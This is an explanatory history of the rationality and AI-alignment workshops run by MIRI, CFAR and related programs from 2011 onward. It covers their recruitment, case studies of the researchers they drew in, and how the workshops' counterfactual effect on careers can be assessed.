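# How MIRI, CFAR and SPARC workshops turned forum readers into AI safety researchers, and how the programs were judged

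## The programs and the people they drew

Between 2011 and 2020, two small nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area ran residential courses for people who wanted to reason better or to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied those risks. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which began as a MIRI project, taught reasoning techniques. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a summer camp for high school students, grew out of the same community. Some attendees later took jobs in alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, and a few started their own organizations.

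### The forum and the institute

Many early participants had first come across the subject on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk that began in 2009. Its founding texts were the Sequences, a long series of essays by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on probability, errors of judgment and machine intelligence. The forum was not large. The blogger Scott Alexander received 1,090 replies to its 2011 questionnaire and concluded in *2011 Survey Results* that he could prove only that 519 people posted there.

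MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, was founded in 2000 and consisted only of Yudkowsky for its first four years. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, such as a yearly conference and the Sequences. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, explained that early that year the institute decided it had done enough movement-building and turned to what it called Friendly AI research, which meant working out, mathematically as far as possible, how to build a very capable AI that stays safe and beneficial.

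That research looked more like mathematical logic than programming. One of the central puzzles concerned an AI that rewrites its own code. Suppose the AI makes a change only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the change is safe. Its successor will also act on proofs in T, so the AI needs to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that no consistent T allows this. The theorem states that if T proves the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ. So if T could prove that sentence for every φ, it would prove every φ, including false ones. The AI therefore has no general way to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, and anyone trying to overcome it needed training in logic.

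MIRI also had a tactical reason to want mathematicians. MIRI (2013) said in its strategy for that year that mathematics could win academic attention more easily than research on AI strategy could. MIRI's first mathematical result seemed to support this. Muehlhauser reported in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on a draft within hours. But in his review of 2013, Muehlhauser conceded that the year's exposure had led to less independent work than he had hoped.

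A reader who had finished the Sequences was still a long way from a job at MIRI, which had hardly any to offer. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time employees, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. Many of the open problems also had no write-up that an outsider could use. Writing up the self-modification problem took about two months of researchers' time, whereas workshop guests heard tutorials on the current problems in the first day or two. MIRI put up a page of recommended textbooks in March 2013. By December the page had drawn more visitors than the donation page, and about a dozen of them had contacted MIRI.

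Outlook also mattered, and it is hard to learn from a textbook or judge from a résumé. In MIRI's *Conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2014), Muehlhauser said the workshops had taught the institute how much it mattered for a researcher to ask "How would an AI use this?" Someone who saw only an interesting logic puzzle could spend all day on work close to the problem without producing anything that helped solve it.

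Nate Soares, a programmer at Google, worked through several of the recommended textbooks before attending a MIRI workshop in 2013. According to Muehlhauser, he could not have got there without that reading. At the workshop, the researchers could watch him work. The attendance lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops* give his affiliation as MIRI by May 2015.

### From boot camp to CFAR

The first camps focused less on mathematics. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and in 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered to address this. From 28 May to 4 June that year, she taught a "minicamp" in Berkeley with Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani. The institute covered tuition, lodging and food, while participants paid for their own travel unless they won a scholarship. There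 were 112 applicants for just over twenty places. Sessions covered probability, bias, existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), body language and fashion.

The Singularity Institute immediately followed with a much longer program. Its *Rationality Boot Camp* announcement described ten weeks of training, six days a week, with room, board and airfare covered. The plan included meditation, drawing lessons, and "Rejection Therapy", in which people practice making requests they expect others to refuse. Applicants had to have read at least some of the Sequences, and the organizers capped the group at about ten. One participant's blog, beginning with *The first four days* (2011), shows that classes were under way by the second week of June.

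Forum members had doubts about the ten-week length. One commenter, Vaniver, compared the plan to army basic training, estimated that it would take 660 hours, and suggested trying a week first. Another wrote that giving up a summer's wages was out of the question. Whether or not these objections were the reason, the organizers did not repeat the ten-week format, and the short minicamp became the model for later programs.

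Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012) advertised three more minicamps for the following year: two three-day camps at $650 and one eight-day camp at $1,500, each for about two dozen people. The instructors included Yudkowsky, Salamon, Muehlhauser, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith. Newcomers who had read at least fifteen posts from the core Sequences should be able to follow the material. Salamon warned that even these fees would not sustain the camps, since each one took about five full-time staff more than a month to prepare.

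These camps turned into CFAR's mainline workshop, its standard course from 2012. About 25 participants spent four and a half days in a shared house with the instructors, taking classes from morning into the evening. They learned techniques such as "trigger-action planning", which means tying a new habit to a specific cue, and "goal factoring", which means listing the separate aims behind an activity and looking for a better way to serve each one. When CFAR announced its return in September 2025, it gave the price from 2012 to 2020 as $3,900, which must refer to the period after the cheap minicamps. Participants could ask for a refund if the workshop had not been worth it.

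Applicants could come from any profession, and the standard workshop was not a course on AI. But in a December 2025 fundraising post for CFAR, Salamon wrote that a large majority of its donations in those years came from donors worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. Many paying guests were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and they had heard that a workshop would make them better at it.

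CFAR (2025) listed 1,317 alumni and about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020. Salamon's post gave a figure of roughly 1,900 guests at programs of four and a half days or longer. Salamon's figure may include programs that CFAR ran jointly with others, but CFAR has not reconciled the two counts.

### MIRI's research workshops

CFAR taught reasoning, while MIRI gathered people to do mathematics. In a meeting recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that MIRI would hold research workshops and, as far as it could, leave the growth of the community to CFAR. Open Philanthropy later became the programs' largest funder and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025.

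The first of these workshops had only four participants. According to MIRI (2013), Yudkowsky met from 11 to 18 November 2012 with Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They worked on the old problem that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences without producing versions of the liar paradox. The four showed that many such paradoxes can be avoided if the language assigns its sentences probabilities instead of calling them true or false.

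MIRI held five workshops in 2013. The April workshop lasted three weeks and had twelve participants, but only five stayed for all of it. MIRI designed it partly as a trial, to learn which problems were tractable and which people were likely to contribute later. The other four, three in Berkeley and one in Oxford, each lasted a week and had eight to thirteen participants. Across the five workshops, 35 researchers took part. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held a faculty post at assistant professor or above, and nearly everyone was under thirty. Muehlhauser considered the lack of experienced researchers a weakness.

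MIRI invited people to its workshops, though they could also apply. Between June and December 2013 it received 227 serious applications. It judged 60 of the applicants promising and was still processing 47 when the year ended. Twenty-three attended a workshop that year, about half of whom had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. MIRI expected to hire two people from the year's workshops.

The format changed after a reunion of past participants in May 2014. In the summer of 2015, MIRI ran six three-day introductory workshops on topics such as decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. From August 2016, it added weekend workshops for people with a background in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The last event on MIRI's list is a July 2018 meeting of summer interns from MIRI and UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

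### A camp for teenagers, a summer school and a course for programmers

SPARC has run every summer since 2012. An alumnus recalls in *SPARC applications are now live* that people around CFAR started it to interest mathematics students in AI alignment and effective altruism, and that its focus has since widened. Open Philanthropy described it in a grant report as a two-week program for top high school students. It now lasts about ten days, takes roughly thirty students and is free. A sister camp, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), followed the same model under CFAR until 2019, when it became independent under the researcher Jan Kulveit.

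In July 2015 MIRI and CFAR combined their methods in the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), a free three-week training program for people who wanted to do alignment research. The organizers arranged it at short notice, on the condition that they could find at least fourteen good participants. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the second edition lasted sixteen days and opened with a four-day CFAR retreat. After a rest day, the fellows took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda, then spent three days working on research topics together, much as at a MIRI research workshop. They spent the last three days practicing forecasting, talking with MIRI researchers and planning later collaboration. The fourteen fellows ranged from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors.

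The 2018 edition, called the *AI Summer Fellows Program*, ran from 27 June to 14 July and had room for twenty or more participants. MIRI (2019) announced the fifth edition, the last known, for 9 to 24 August 2019.

By then MIRI also wanted programmers. In a 2018 newsletter it mentioned a new "engineer-oriented workshop series" with CFAR, called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which began that February and ran about nine times a year with around fifteen guests. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* page described free four-day workshops in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, with travel paid from anywhere in the world. Most of the staff came from MIRI and CFAR. CFAR (2019) reported that about half the curriculum covered reasoning techniques and half the alignment problem. It stated that the purpose was to recruit and train programmers for technical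 alignment research, so the workshops also served as a stage in MIRI's hiring.

CFAR ran roughly the same number of workshop days in each of the three years to 2019, but it shifted about a third of its staff time to the new AIRCS series. AIRCS and MSFP together made up about half of CFAR's workshop output in 2018 and 2019. The last AIRCS workshops took place in early 2020, shortly before the pandemic.

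| Program | Years | Length | Participants | Cost to them | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minicamp | 2011 | 8 days | just over 20 | travel only | Singularity Institute |
| Rationality Boot Camp | 2011 | 10 weeks | about 10 | free, with airfare | Singularity Institute |
| 2012 minicamps | 2012 | 3 or 8 days | about 24 | $650 or $1,500 | future CFAR and MIRI staff |
| CFAR mainline workshop | 2012 to early 2020; again from 2025 | 4.5 days | about 25 | $3,900 before 2020 | CFAR |
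| MIRI research workshop | 2012 to 2018 | mostly 3 to 7 days | 4 to 20 | no fee listed | MIRI |
| SPARC | 2012 to present | 10 days to 2 weeks | about 30 | free | its own instructors |
| MSFP | 2015 to 2019 | 2 to 3 weeks | 14 to about 24 | free | MIRI and CFAR |
| AIRCS | 2018 to early 2020 | 4 to 5 days | about 15 | free, with travel | MIRI and CFAR |

### Who came

The programs recruited from different groups, which matters for any later claim about their effect. The early camps recruited on LessWrong and expected guests to know the Sequences. MIRI's research workshops drew on much the same population, though less exclusively. Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, who attended in September 2013, had already been developing decision theory on the forum and a related mailing list, while the mathematician John Baez, a guest that December, was an established academic. CFAR's mainline workshop seldom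 advertised, and people generally heard of it through LessWrong or from co-workers, often at technology companies. Nobody seems to have published the share of forum readers at any of these events, so it is hard to be more precise than to say the programs drew heavily on them. Still, anyone who had read several hundred pages on AI risk before applying was already quite interested in the subject.

AIRCS recruited more widely. Its organizers sought functional programmers, who build software out of mathematical functions, because they thought that style of thinking suited the problem of AI safety. Physicists and mathematicians could apply too. Some of these people no doubt read LessWrong as well, but the forum was no longer the main route to the workshops.

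SPARC picked students for mathematical and scientific talent, at an age when few had chosen a career. Some came from mathematics competitions. In a recent appeal for funds, SPARC noted that three of the year's students had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is a high proportion of a class of about thirty, given how few people reach the Olympiad. Still, most of the students had not competed there, and SPARC did not evidently require a contest result for entry.

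### The organizations in 2026

CFAR went mostly quiet after early 2020, though it was taking applications for workshops in Prague in July 2022. It held two pilot workshops in November 2025 and January 2026, with part-time instructors and fees of $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. It then fell short of a fundraising goal but announced another workshop for 30 September to 4 October 2026. About two-thirds of the material comes from the old curriculum, but Salamon wrote in December 2025 that CFAR no longer starts from the goal of recruiting people into AI safety.

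In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, the kind of work it once recruited for. Its website has since carried a banner for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI. MIRI has no regular workshop series, but SPARC still runs each summer.

### What it means to say that a workshop made a difference

The organizers often asked participants whether they were glad they had come. The average answer was 9.3 out of 10 at the 2011 minicamp and 9.2 at CFAR's workshops before 2020, and the median was 8.5 among newcomers to MIRI's workshops in 2013. Participants plainly enjoyed the programs, but these ratings don't measure whether the programs changed anyone's career.

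A donor or critic wants to know a workshop's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if a participant had not attended. In an invented example, Priya is a graduate student in topology who has never thought of AI as a career. She goes to a workshop in 2014, joins a research institute at the start of 2015 and stays for ten years. Without the workshop, she would have remained a topologist. The effect in her case is ten years of alignment research, minus the topology research she would have done in that time.

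Acceleration is a counterfactual effect in which a person takes the same path sooner. Tom, also invented, is a programmer who has read about AI risk for years and plans to apply for a research post in 2017, once he has paid off his student loans. At a workshop he meets people who persuade him to apply now, and he too starts at the beginning of 2015. Ten years later he has done ten years of research instead of eight. The workshop added two years of research rather than a whole career, though two early years may be worth a lot in a very small field.

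A count of alumni with research jobs would treat Priya and Tom the same. To tell them apart, we would need to know what each would have done without the workshop. Asking them helps only so much, because Tom may sincerely believe that the workshop changed his life even if it didn't. CFAR acknowledged in its 2019 progress report that even in the clearest cases, neither its staff nor the participants were well placed to predict what would have happened if they had never met.

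## How a workshop led to a job

People who went from a workshop to a job at MIRI describe much the same steps, though there was no fixed timetable. Somebody at MIRI noticed them through their online posts, a job application or a researcher's recommendation. They went to a workshop, sometimes after an interview, and spent several days in classes and long conversations with people who might later hire them. Some also worked through a career question with the staff. Afterwards they might attend another workshop or take an unpaid research role, and a few then received a job offer. By 2019 MIRI was also paying at least some candidates to do a trial task, which could come before the workshop.

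MIRI made this effort because suitable people were scarce. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI from 2015, thought the research team was so short of talent between 2013 and 2016 that if one of its researchers had not joined, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team instead of hiring someone else. CFAR (2017) reported this view in case studies about its alumni. If Soares was right, it was worth spending a week getting to know one good candidate.

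Anna Salamon of CFAR said that some guests at AIRCS, the workshops for programmers, went straight to MIRI, while others came back for several more workshops over months or years as they got to know the field. Some joined other research groups. Others found that AI safety didn't suit them, which she said was also a good result.

### Working through a career question

Of the steps from workshop to job, the career conversation looks least like ordinary recruitment. MIRI had already discussed a full-time job with Benya Fallenstein, who became one of its early research hires, but leaving her PhD program felt impossible for reasons she found hard to put into words. Shortly after a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked it over with a staff member and concluded that the drawbacks could be fixed. She used goal factoring, among other techniques.

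*Goal Factoring*, a chapter of CFAR's workshop handbook, breaks the technique into five steps. Suppose MIRI has offered Priya, the hypothetical topologist, a job when she has two years left in her PhD.

1. Choose an action to examine. Priya picks finishing the PhD.
2. Prepare to accept any answer. Finishing may turn out to be the best way to get what she wants, or it may not. If she has already ruled one of these out, the rest is a waste of time.
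3. Split the action into goals. She wants a qualification to fall back on and a supervisor who catches the errors in her proofs, and she doesn't want to let that supervisor down. Then she tries the "button test". If pressing a button would give her all of this without another day in the department, would she press it? She hesitates, and realizes that her visa depends on her being a student. That goes on the list as well.
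4. Look for other ways to reach each goal, one at a time. She could ask for a year's leave instead of quitting. A MIRI researcher could read her proofs. She could write up her finished results with her supervisor before she goes, and ask whether MIRI would sponsor a work visa.
5. Check the plan against reality. She imagines that a year has passed and the plan has failed. The likeliest reason is that her leave ran out while she was busy, so she picks a date by which she has to decide.

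CFAR's example is its co-founder Michael Smith, known as Valentine, who was teaching and resented the hours he spent grading. Using the button test, he found two purposes of grading that he had missed. He eventually had students correct their own tests in red pen, problem by problem, during the test. CFAR described the technique as "anecdotally strong" and acknowledged that it did not come from any body of psychological research.

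The result depends heavily on which action the participant examines first. Priya examined the PhD, so she spent her afternoon thinking of ways to do without it. If she had examined the MIRI post instead, she would have asked what the post was for, and might have found that she could get most of that by spending her summers in Berkeley. The instructions don't tell her to examine both, so a staff member who hopes she'll take the job may be able to sway her just by suggesting that she start with the PhD.

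Double crux is a technique for two people who disagree. In a 2016 article, CFAR called it one of its newer concepts, so it probably came too late to help Fallenstein. Dan, a CFAR staff member, thought it would be especially useful in an argument over "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating the money instead of working on a problem directly. Many workshop guests faced that choice.

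A crux is a belief that supports another belief, so someone who gave up the crux might well give up the other belief too. In *Double Crux*, another handbook chapter, Duncan Sabien defined a double crux as a statement that two people disagree about and that could change either person's mind on the original question.

Suppose Priya thinks she should finish her PhD before joining MIRI, while Sam, an invented instructor, thinks she should go now. They first make the question concrete by asking whether she should start in January 2015 or in the fall of 2016. Then each looks for something that would change their mind. Priya believes that two more years of supervised research would make her much better at MIRI's problems. Sam doubts it, because those problems have little to do with topology. Each would change their answer if they turned out to be wrong about this, which makes it a double crux. It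 is easier to investigate than the original question, because Priya can talk to researchers who joined MIRI with and without doctorates, or spend two weeks on an open problem and see what she's missing.

Before she does, they check that they have found the real disagreement. Priya imagines learning that Sam was right, and notices that she still wants to stay because she is afraid that nobody will employ her if MIRI closes. Her stated reason wasn't her only one, so they repeat the process. Sabien counted the conversation as a success if both people accepted the same if-then statements, even if they still disagreed about whether the "if" part was true.

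Sabien called the method preliminary and noted that nobody had formally studied it. It also relies on Sam to admit it if his main concern is that MIRI is short of people. Sabien pointed out that people who want to win an argument tend to bury their real reasons among lesser ones. One reader of the chapter objected that people who practice double crux look for answers in their own heads, and compared them to two people with no medical training who debate whether a surgeon is cutting correctly without ever opening a textbook. Two people in a workshop house could easily argue about the academic job market without looking anything up.

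### Nate Soares

Soares got to MIRI largely by studying on his own. In 2013 he introduced himself on LessWrong as Nate, aged 23, and explained that he had read some of Yudkowsky's essays on quantum physics in 2008 and his Harry Potter fan fiction in 2010, but had moved on each time. Since his teens he had been working on his own plan to save the world by designing a better system of government. In late 2012 his research kept leading him back to LessWrong, and he read the Sequences. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI about AI.

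He started donating to MIRI and, on 11 August, began to study the mathematics. He had degrees in computer science and economics but had taken only two college math courses outside the computer science department. Over the next eighteen weeks he studied for just under 500 hours, before and after work at Google and on weekends. He worked on seven textbooks, on subjects including set theory and computability, and finished five. He also studied MIRI's papers and wrote summaries of two. He posted reviews of the books as he went, and at least one LessWrong reader followed his progress with growing excitement. Under the strain, he lost a little weight and twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep.

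MIRI invited Soares to the first two days of its December 2013 workshop and told him he could stay longer if things went well. He also treated the visit as a trial. If he couldn't do the math, he planned to keep donating and return to his ideas about government. He stayed and helped Fallenstein reach a result about "tiling agents", MIRI's name for AI systems that build successors like themselves.

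About three weeks later, MIRI asked Soares to become a research associate, an unpaid role. MIRI expected that most of its future researchers would spend some time as associates first, which gave both sides more time to assess each other. Soares kept his job at Google until he joined MIRI full-time on 1 April 2014. According to CFAR's case study, MIRI took him on because Fallenstein asked about him, and he expected that without her it would have taken him at least a couple more years to get involved. His estimate concerns Fallenstein's influence rather than the workshop's, and he was clearly already trying to get involved, having just spent 500 hours on logic textbooks. But he and Fallenstein did work on a problem together at the workshop.

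Soares (2015), in *Introductions*, counted a dozen papers in his first year or so, six of them for MIRI's technical agenda. He also put together a research guide for students who wanted to enter the field, which gave later self-taught applicants better guidance than he'd had. Victoria Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, reported his appointment as executive director on 11 May, and he took over on 1 June, about eighteen months after his first workshop.

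As director, Soares relied on the same route to find other people. Ten days into the job, Soares (2015) told effective altruists in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* that MIRI was "talent-constrained", with three researchers and a fourth due in August. He thought MIRI could fix the shortage within six months, and pointed to the research workshops planned for that summer and the first summer fellows program in July. He said MIRI might well hire a handful of people by the end of the year. When someone asked how MIRI measured its success, one measure he listed was the number of people who had attended a workshop.

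### Arthur Milchior

Arthur Milchior, a French researcher in logic and automata theory, needed a job. In February 2019 he saw a Facebook post, written by MIRI recruiter Buck Shlegeris and shared by Yudkowsky, that encouraged effective altruists who were software engineers to apply to MIRI. Milchior had read Yudkowsky's fiction and essays, but he didn't consider himself an effective altruist or exactly a software engineer, and he doubted that AI was as dangerous as MIRI believed. He decided to apply and let MIRI judge whether he would fit.

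Milchior took an online quiz, which he found extremely easy, and then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. He admitted that he had read little of MIRI's work and wasn't convinced of the risk, and he assumed the process would stop there. But the researcher went on to a technical interview, and MIRI then invited him to an AIRCS workshop in California. It also gave him a programming task to do over two seven-hour days and paid him for the time. Two hours at MIRI's rate paid more than a French doctoral student earned in a day. Milchior had never heard of an employer paying for a job interview. Shlegeris later explained that paying for trial work was good practice and that the rate was lower than a Bay Area software contractor would get.

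The workshop lasted four days and five nights. Guests attended sessions of about seventy minutes in small groups, some on CFAR's techniques and some on AI. They also did a lot of "circling", a group exercise in which people try to notice and describe what they are feeling. Milchior joined two small circles and a long one with everybody. Another guest asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI.

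Milchior's trouble was that the workshop was also a job interview. As he understood the circles, he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings, in front of people who might hire him. When the instructors asked guests to practice a technique on a personal problem, his biggest problem was that he had no salary, and the instructor helping him might have a say in whether he got one. He also had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop before he knew whether he had got the job.

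Milchior also held back during a talk by Shlegeris, who compared the power of modern computers with that of brains and of evolution as a whole, and asked the guests what was wrong with the argument. Milchior thought a lot was wrong with it. It reminded him of students in his programming classes who wondered why their code didn't work, when he couldn't see why they had expected it to. He gave a narrower answer, partly because the full one was hard to explain and partly because he thought it wouldn't help his chances. Being assessed made it harder for MIRI to find out how he thought.

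By the end of the workshop, Milchior still didn't know what a developer would do at MIRI. One staff member had told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks. During a trip to the beach, he told Shlegeris how awkward he found the arrangement. Shlegeris saw the problem but, as Milchior remembered it, said the organizers could do nothing about it. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI didn't want to move forward with him for now.

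When Milchior published an account of all this, Shlegeris replied at length and confirmed its central point, that the workshop had made the difference. Before the workshop, his best guess had been that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI right away. But he considered him very smart and a good programmer, and thought the invitation was worth a gamble. Milchior did well on the paid task, as Shlegeris had expected. The workshop then convinced Shlegeris that his first guess had been right. He agreed that assessing people at such an event was awkward, and wished he knew how to do it better. However, he thought Milchior had described circling badly, and believed he had warned Milchior that some of the week would be uncomfortable.

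Milchior answered that he would have liked to know about the first guess beforehand. He thought MIRI was unusual enough that it might have wanted programmers who could learn about AI safety on the job. He conceded that he might have been warned and forgotten. Another guest pointed out that Milchior had misreported the guest's views on simulating a worm's nervous system, and Milchior said he was starting to be alarmed by how much he had got wrong. Some of his details may therefore be wrong, but he and Shlegeris agreed on what had decided the matter and that the setting was awkward. Milchior was glad he had gone and hoped readers would take his account as a positive one.

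Soares was also being evaluated at his workshop, but he knew it, and he had a job at Google to go back to. He spent his workshop days on the kind of work that MIRI later paid him to do, whereas Milchior spent much of his time on feelings and personal problems.

Salamon also replied to Milchior that AIRCS was "not entirely a MIRI recruiting program", though it was partly one, and that she hoped the organizers would eventually find a better format.

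### Was CFAR a recruiting arm of MIRI?

People had been arguing for years about how far the same description applied to CFAR as a whole. Until late 2016 CFAR presented itself as "cause-neutral", meaning that it taught people to reason well without favoring any particular use of that skill. *Metrics and Milestones*, part of a CFAR grant proposal, says the organization's mission included "pointing competent people at important problems", a phrase that doesn't specify who decides which problems are important.

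On 3 December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety and humanity's long-term survival. She thought work on AI safety lacked good collective thinking more than it lacked supporters. CFAR would therefore concentrate on AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and people seriously interested in how thinking works. It would continue its ordinary workshops, partly because it still depended on the fees.

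The announcement bothered people who had valued CFAR's separation from MIRI. One recent guest had been willing to come partly because CFAR was separate, or "at least pretends to be separate", from MIRI, with which it shared staff and office space. A donor who had attended a minicamp in 2011 expected to stop giving. The donor argued that if nearly everyone at CFAR put AI risk first, they would be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that led others to the same conclusion. A supporter of the change replied that people can plan together more easily when they all know that the others are committed to AI safety.

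Others objected even though they shared the concern about AI. They wanted CFAR to stay neutral so that it could keep attracting people who might be put off by an open focus on AI. They conceded a good deal to the critics by treating neutrality as a better way to recruit.

Nine days later Salamon set out which parts of neutrality CFAR would keep. It would give participants all the information they would want, including information the staff considered misleading, and introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever their views. It would avoid anything that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known", meaning methods that depend on participants not understanding them. She also admitted that she had "goofed this up" with two senior staff members, Smith and Julia Galef, who had joined CFAR in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organization. She put this down to poor planning rather than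 deceit.

On the discussion site Arbital, Stephanie Zolayvar's *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (2016) described the change in CFAR's purpose as a partial move toward AI safety. Salamon disliked the wording and suggested "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but added that she hadn't figured out how to say it clearly.

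In October 2021 a former staff member wrote that most of CFAR's effort, programs and teaching from 2015 to 2018 was not meant to funnel people into MIRI. CFAR did run a few programs for that purpose, such as the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, and staff at its regular workshops looked out for people who might suit MIRI. According to the former staff member, the balance shifted with AIRCS, which a few employees started as a more or less independent project and which grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. Someone still at CFAR added in another comment that MIRI had paid the direct costs of AIRCS and lent it researchers, because MIRI was hiring for research programs that it later ended.

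About half of CFAR's workshop output in 2018 and 2019 went to AIRCS and the summer fellows program. CFAR judged that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and advised readers who thought little of MIRI's research to lower their estimate of CFAR accordingly. But it also tried to help other groups recruit, and AIRCS covered approaches to alignment other than MIRI's, including Paul Christiano's.

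The answer therefore depends on the year and the program. AIRCS was in large part a recruiting program, and MIRI paid for it as one. The mainline workshop was mainly a course in reasoning, judging by how the staff and guests spent their time. But scouting takes very little time. An instructor who notices one promising mathematician among 25 guests and puts her in touch with MIRI is recruiting without changing the schedule, and this would not appear in any figure for workshop output. By the standard Salamon set in 2016, such scouting was acceptable if it would have worked just as well if the guests had known about it.

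## The case that the workshops supplied researchers and founders

CFAR cited its alumni as evidence of what its workshops had achieved. The argument was roughly that hardly anybody worked on AI risk and MIRI could pay more researchers than it could find, so a workshop that produced even one more researcher could change which problems the field worked on.

### Why one more researcher could matter

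In her December 2025 post for CFAR, Anna Salamon estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about five full-time people in 2008, spread across perhaps twenty individuals. By December 2019, CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at five leading organizations, still only about as many people as the faculty of one large mathematics department.

In most professions, somebody else would have taken a new recruit's job, so the recruit adds only the difference between the two of them. If Priya, the invented topologist, won a university post for which two hundred people applied, the runner-up would have done the job, probably almost as well. If Nate Soares was right about how short of talent MIRI was, it had no runner-up, and the work Priya did after joining in 2014 would not otherwise have been done. On a team of five or six people, a new colleague with her own interests may also bring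 a new line of research.

The claim about money is easiest to check for 2019. MIRI set out to raise $1 million that December and raised $601,120, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020). MIRI (2019) expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, so the shortfall was only roughly 6 percent of a year's budget. MIRI also planned to add around ten research staff by the end of 2021.

The Long-Term Future Fund had reached a similar view that spring, when it gave MIRI only $50,000. Oliver Habryka explained the decision in the fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report. He admired MIRI's team but considered its funding "solid", so he thought an extra dollar would achieve less there. But he also wrote that the community working on existential risk had been short of money for many years, which had kept salaries low. The premise that funding was solid therefore seems to fit MIRI better than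 the field as a whole.

### The researchers who joined MIRI

In January 2017, CFAR published case studies of alumni whose work it considered relevant to existential risk, along with guesses about what they would have done without CFAR. Most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop by then. MIRI had six research fellows, and CFAR alumni led both of its research agendas.

Benya Fallenstein led the agenda on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. She had worked with MIRI while at the University of Vienna, before the workshop that helped her decide to leave her PhD. CFAR gave no estimate of what she would have done without the workshop.

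Soares credited Fallenstein with much of MIRI's success in shifting to pure technical research, both for her own results and because she had done the most to create its research culture. She also attracted other researchers, including Soares. He helped MIRI prepare for an important AI safety conference in January 2015, and as director he recruited others. If CFAR brought in Fallenstein, it deserves some credit for Soares joining MIRI, and perhaps a little for the people he hired.

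This is a good reason to think that a few recruits could matter more than one would expect from their number. It also means that CFAR's credit depends heavily on the first recruit. If there was an even chance that Fallenstein would have solved her problem with the PhD by herself a few months later, CFAR's expected share of the credit for everything she set in motion would fall by about half.

Jessica Taylor led MIRI's other agenda, on AI systems built by machine learning. When she came to a CFAR workshop in January 2015, she was already part of the Bay Area community around LessWrong and planned to do machine learning research at Google, hoping it would help with AI safety. She spent much of the workshop thinking about her career, using goal factoring and talking to staff and other guests, and decided to join MIRI, where she started that August. Taylor thought that without CFAR she would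 probably still have joined MIRI, but later, and she put the chance that she would never have joined at between 10 and 50 percent. Soares guessed that without her, MIRI would probably have had no machine learning agenda.

Scott Garrabrant was a mathematics PhD student at UCLA and had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems when he attended the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) in July 2015. He had a year left in his PhD and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. The program led him to choose MIRI and encouraged him to "graduate at a weird time", as he put it. He finished the PhD in five months and joined MIRI in December. He guessed that without CFAR he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc instead.

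The half-year mattered because Garrabrant was mainly responsible for logical induction, which Soares considered MIRI's most important result in five years. Logical induction is a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as the claim that some very distant decimal digit of pi is a 7. Standard probability theory treats a reasoner as knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it allows this claim only a probability of 0 or 1. Yet someone who hasn't calculated the digit would reasonably say one in ten. Logical induction treats such probabilities as prices in a market where traders buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices never came to reflect a pattern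 that such a trader could spot, the trader could exploit it forever, so the prices must eventually reflect it.

Patrick LaVictoire took the longest route into AI safety. He attended a CFAR workshop in 2012, when he couldn't decide between an academic career and a job as a data scientist. What he learned there helped him decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley, and the workshop also strengthened his ties to people around MIRI. He went on to attend MIRI's own workshops, helped write a paper and joined the staff in 2015. He later estimated that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 percent to about 60 percent, but warned that he didn't expect to be especially accurate about such things.

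By LaVictoire's estimate, of a hundred people in his position in 2012, sixty would end up at MIRI with CFAR and thirty without it. If CFAR deterred nobody from joining MIRI, those thirty are among the sixty, and the other thirty owe their jobs to CFAR. LaVictoire did end up at MIRI, so he is one of the sixty, and the chance that CFAR made the difference for him is 30 out of 60, or one half, which is at the top of Taylor's range.

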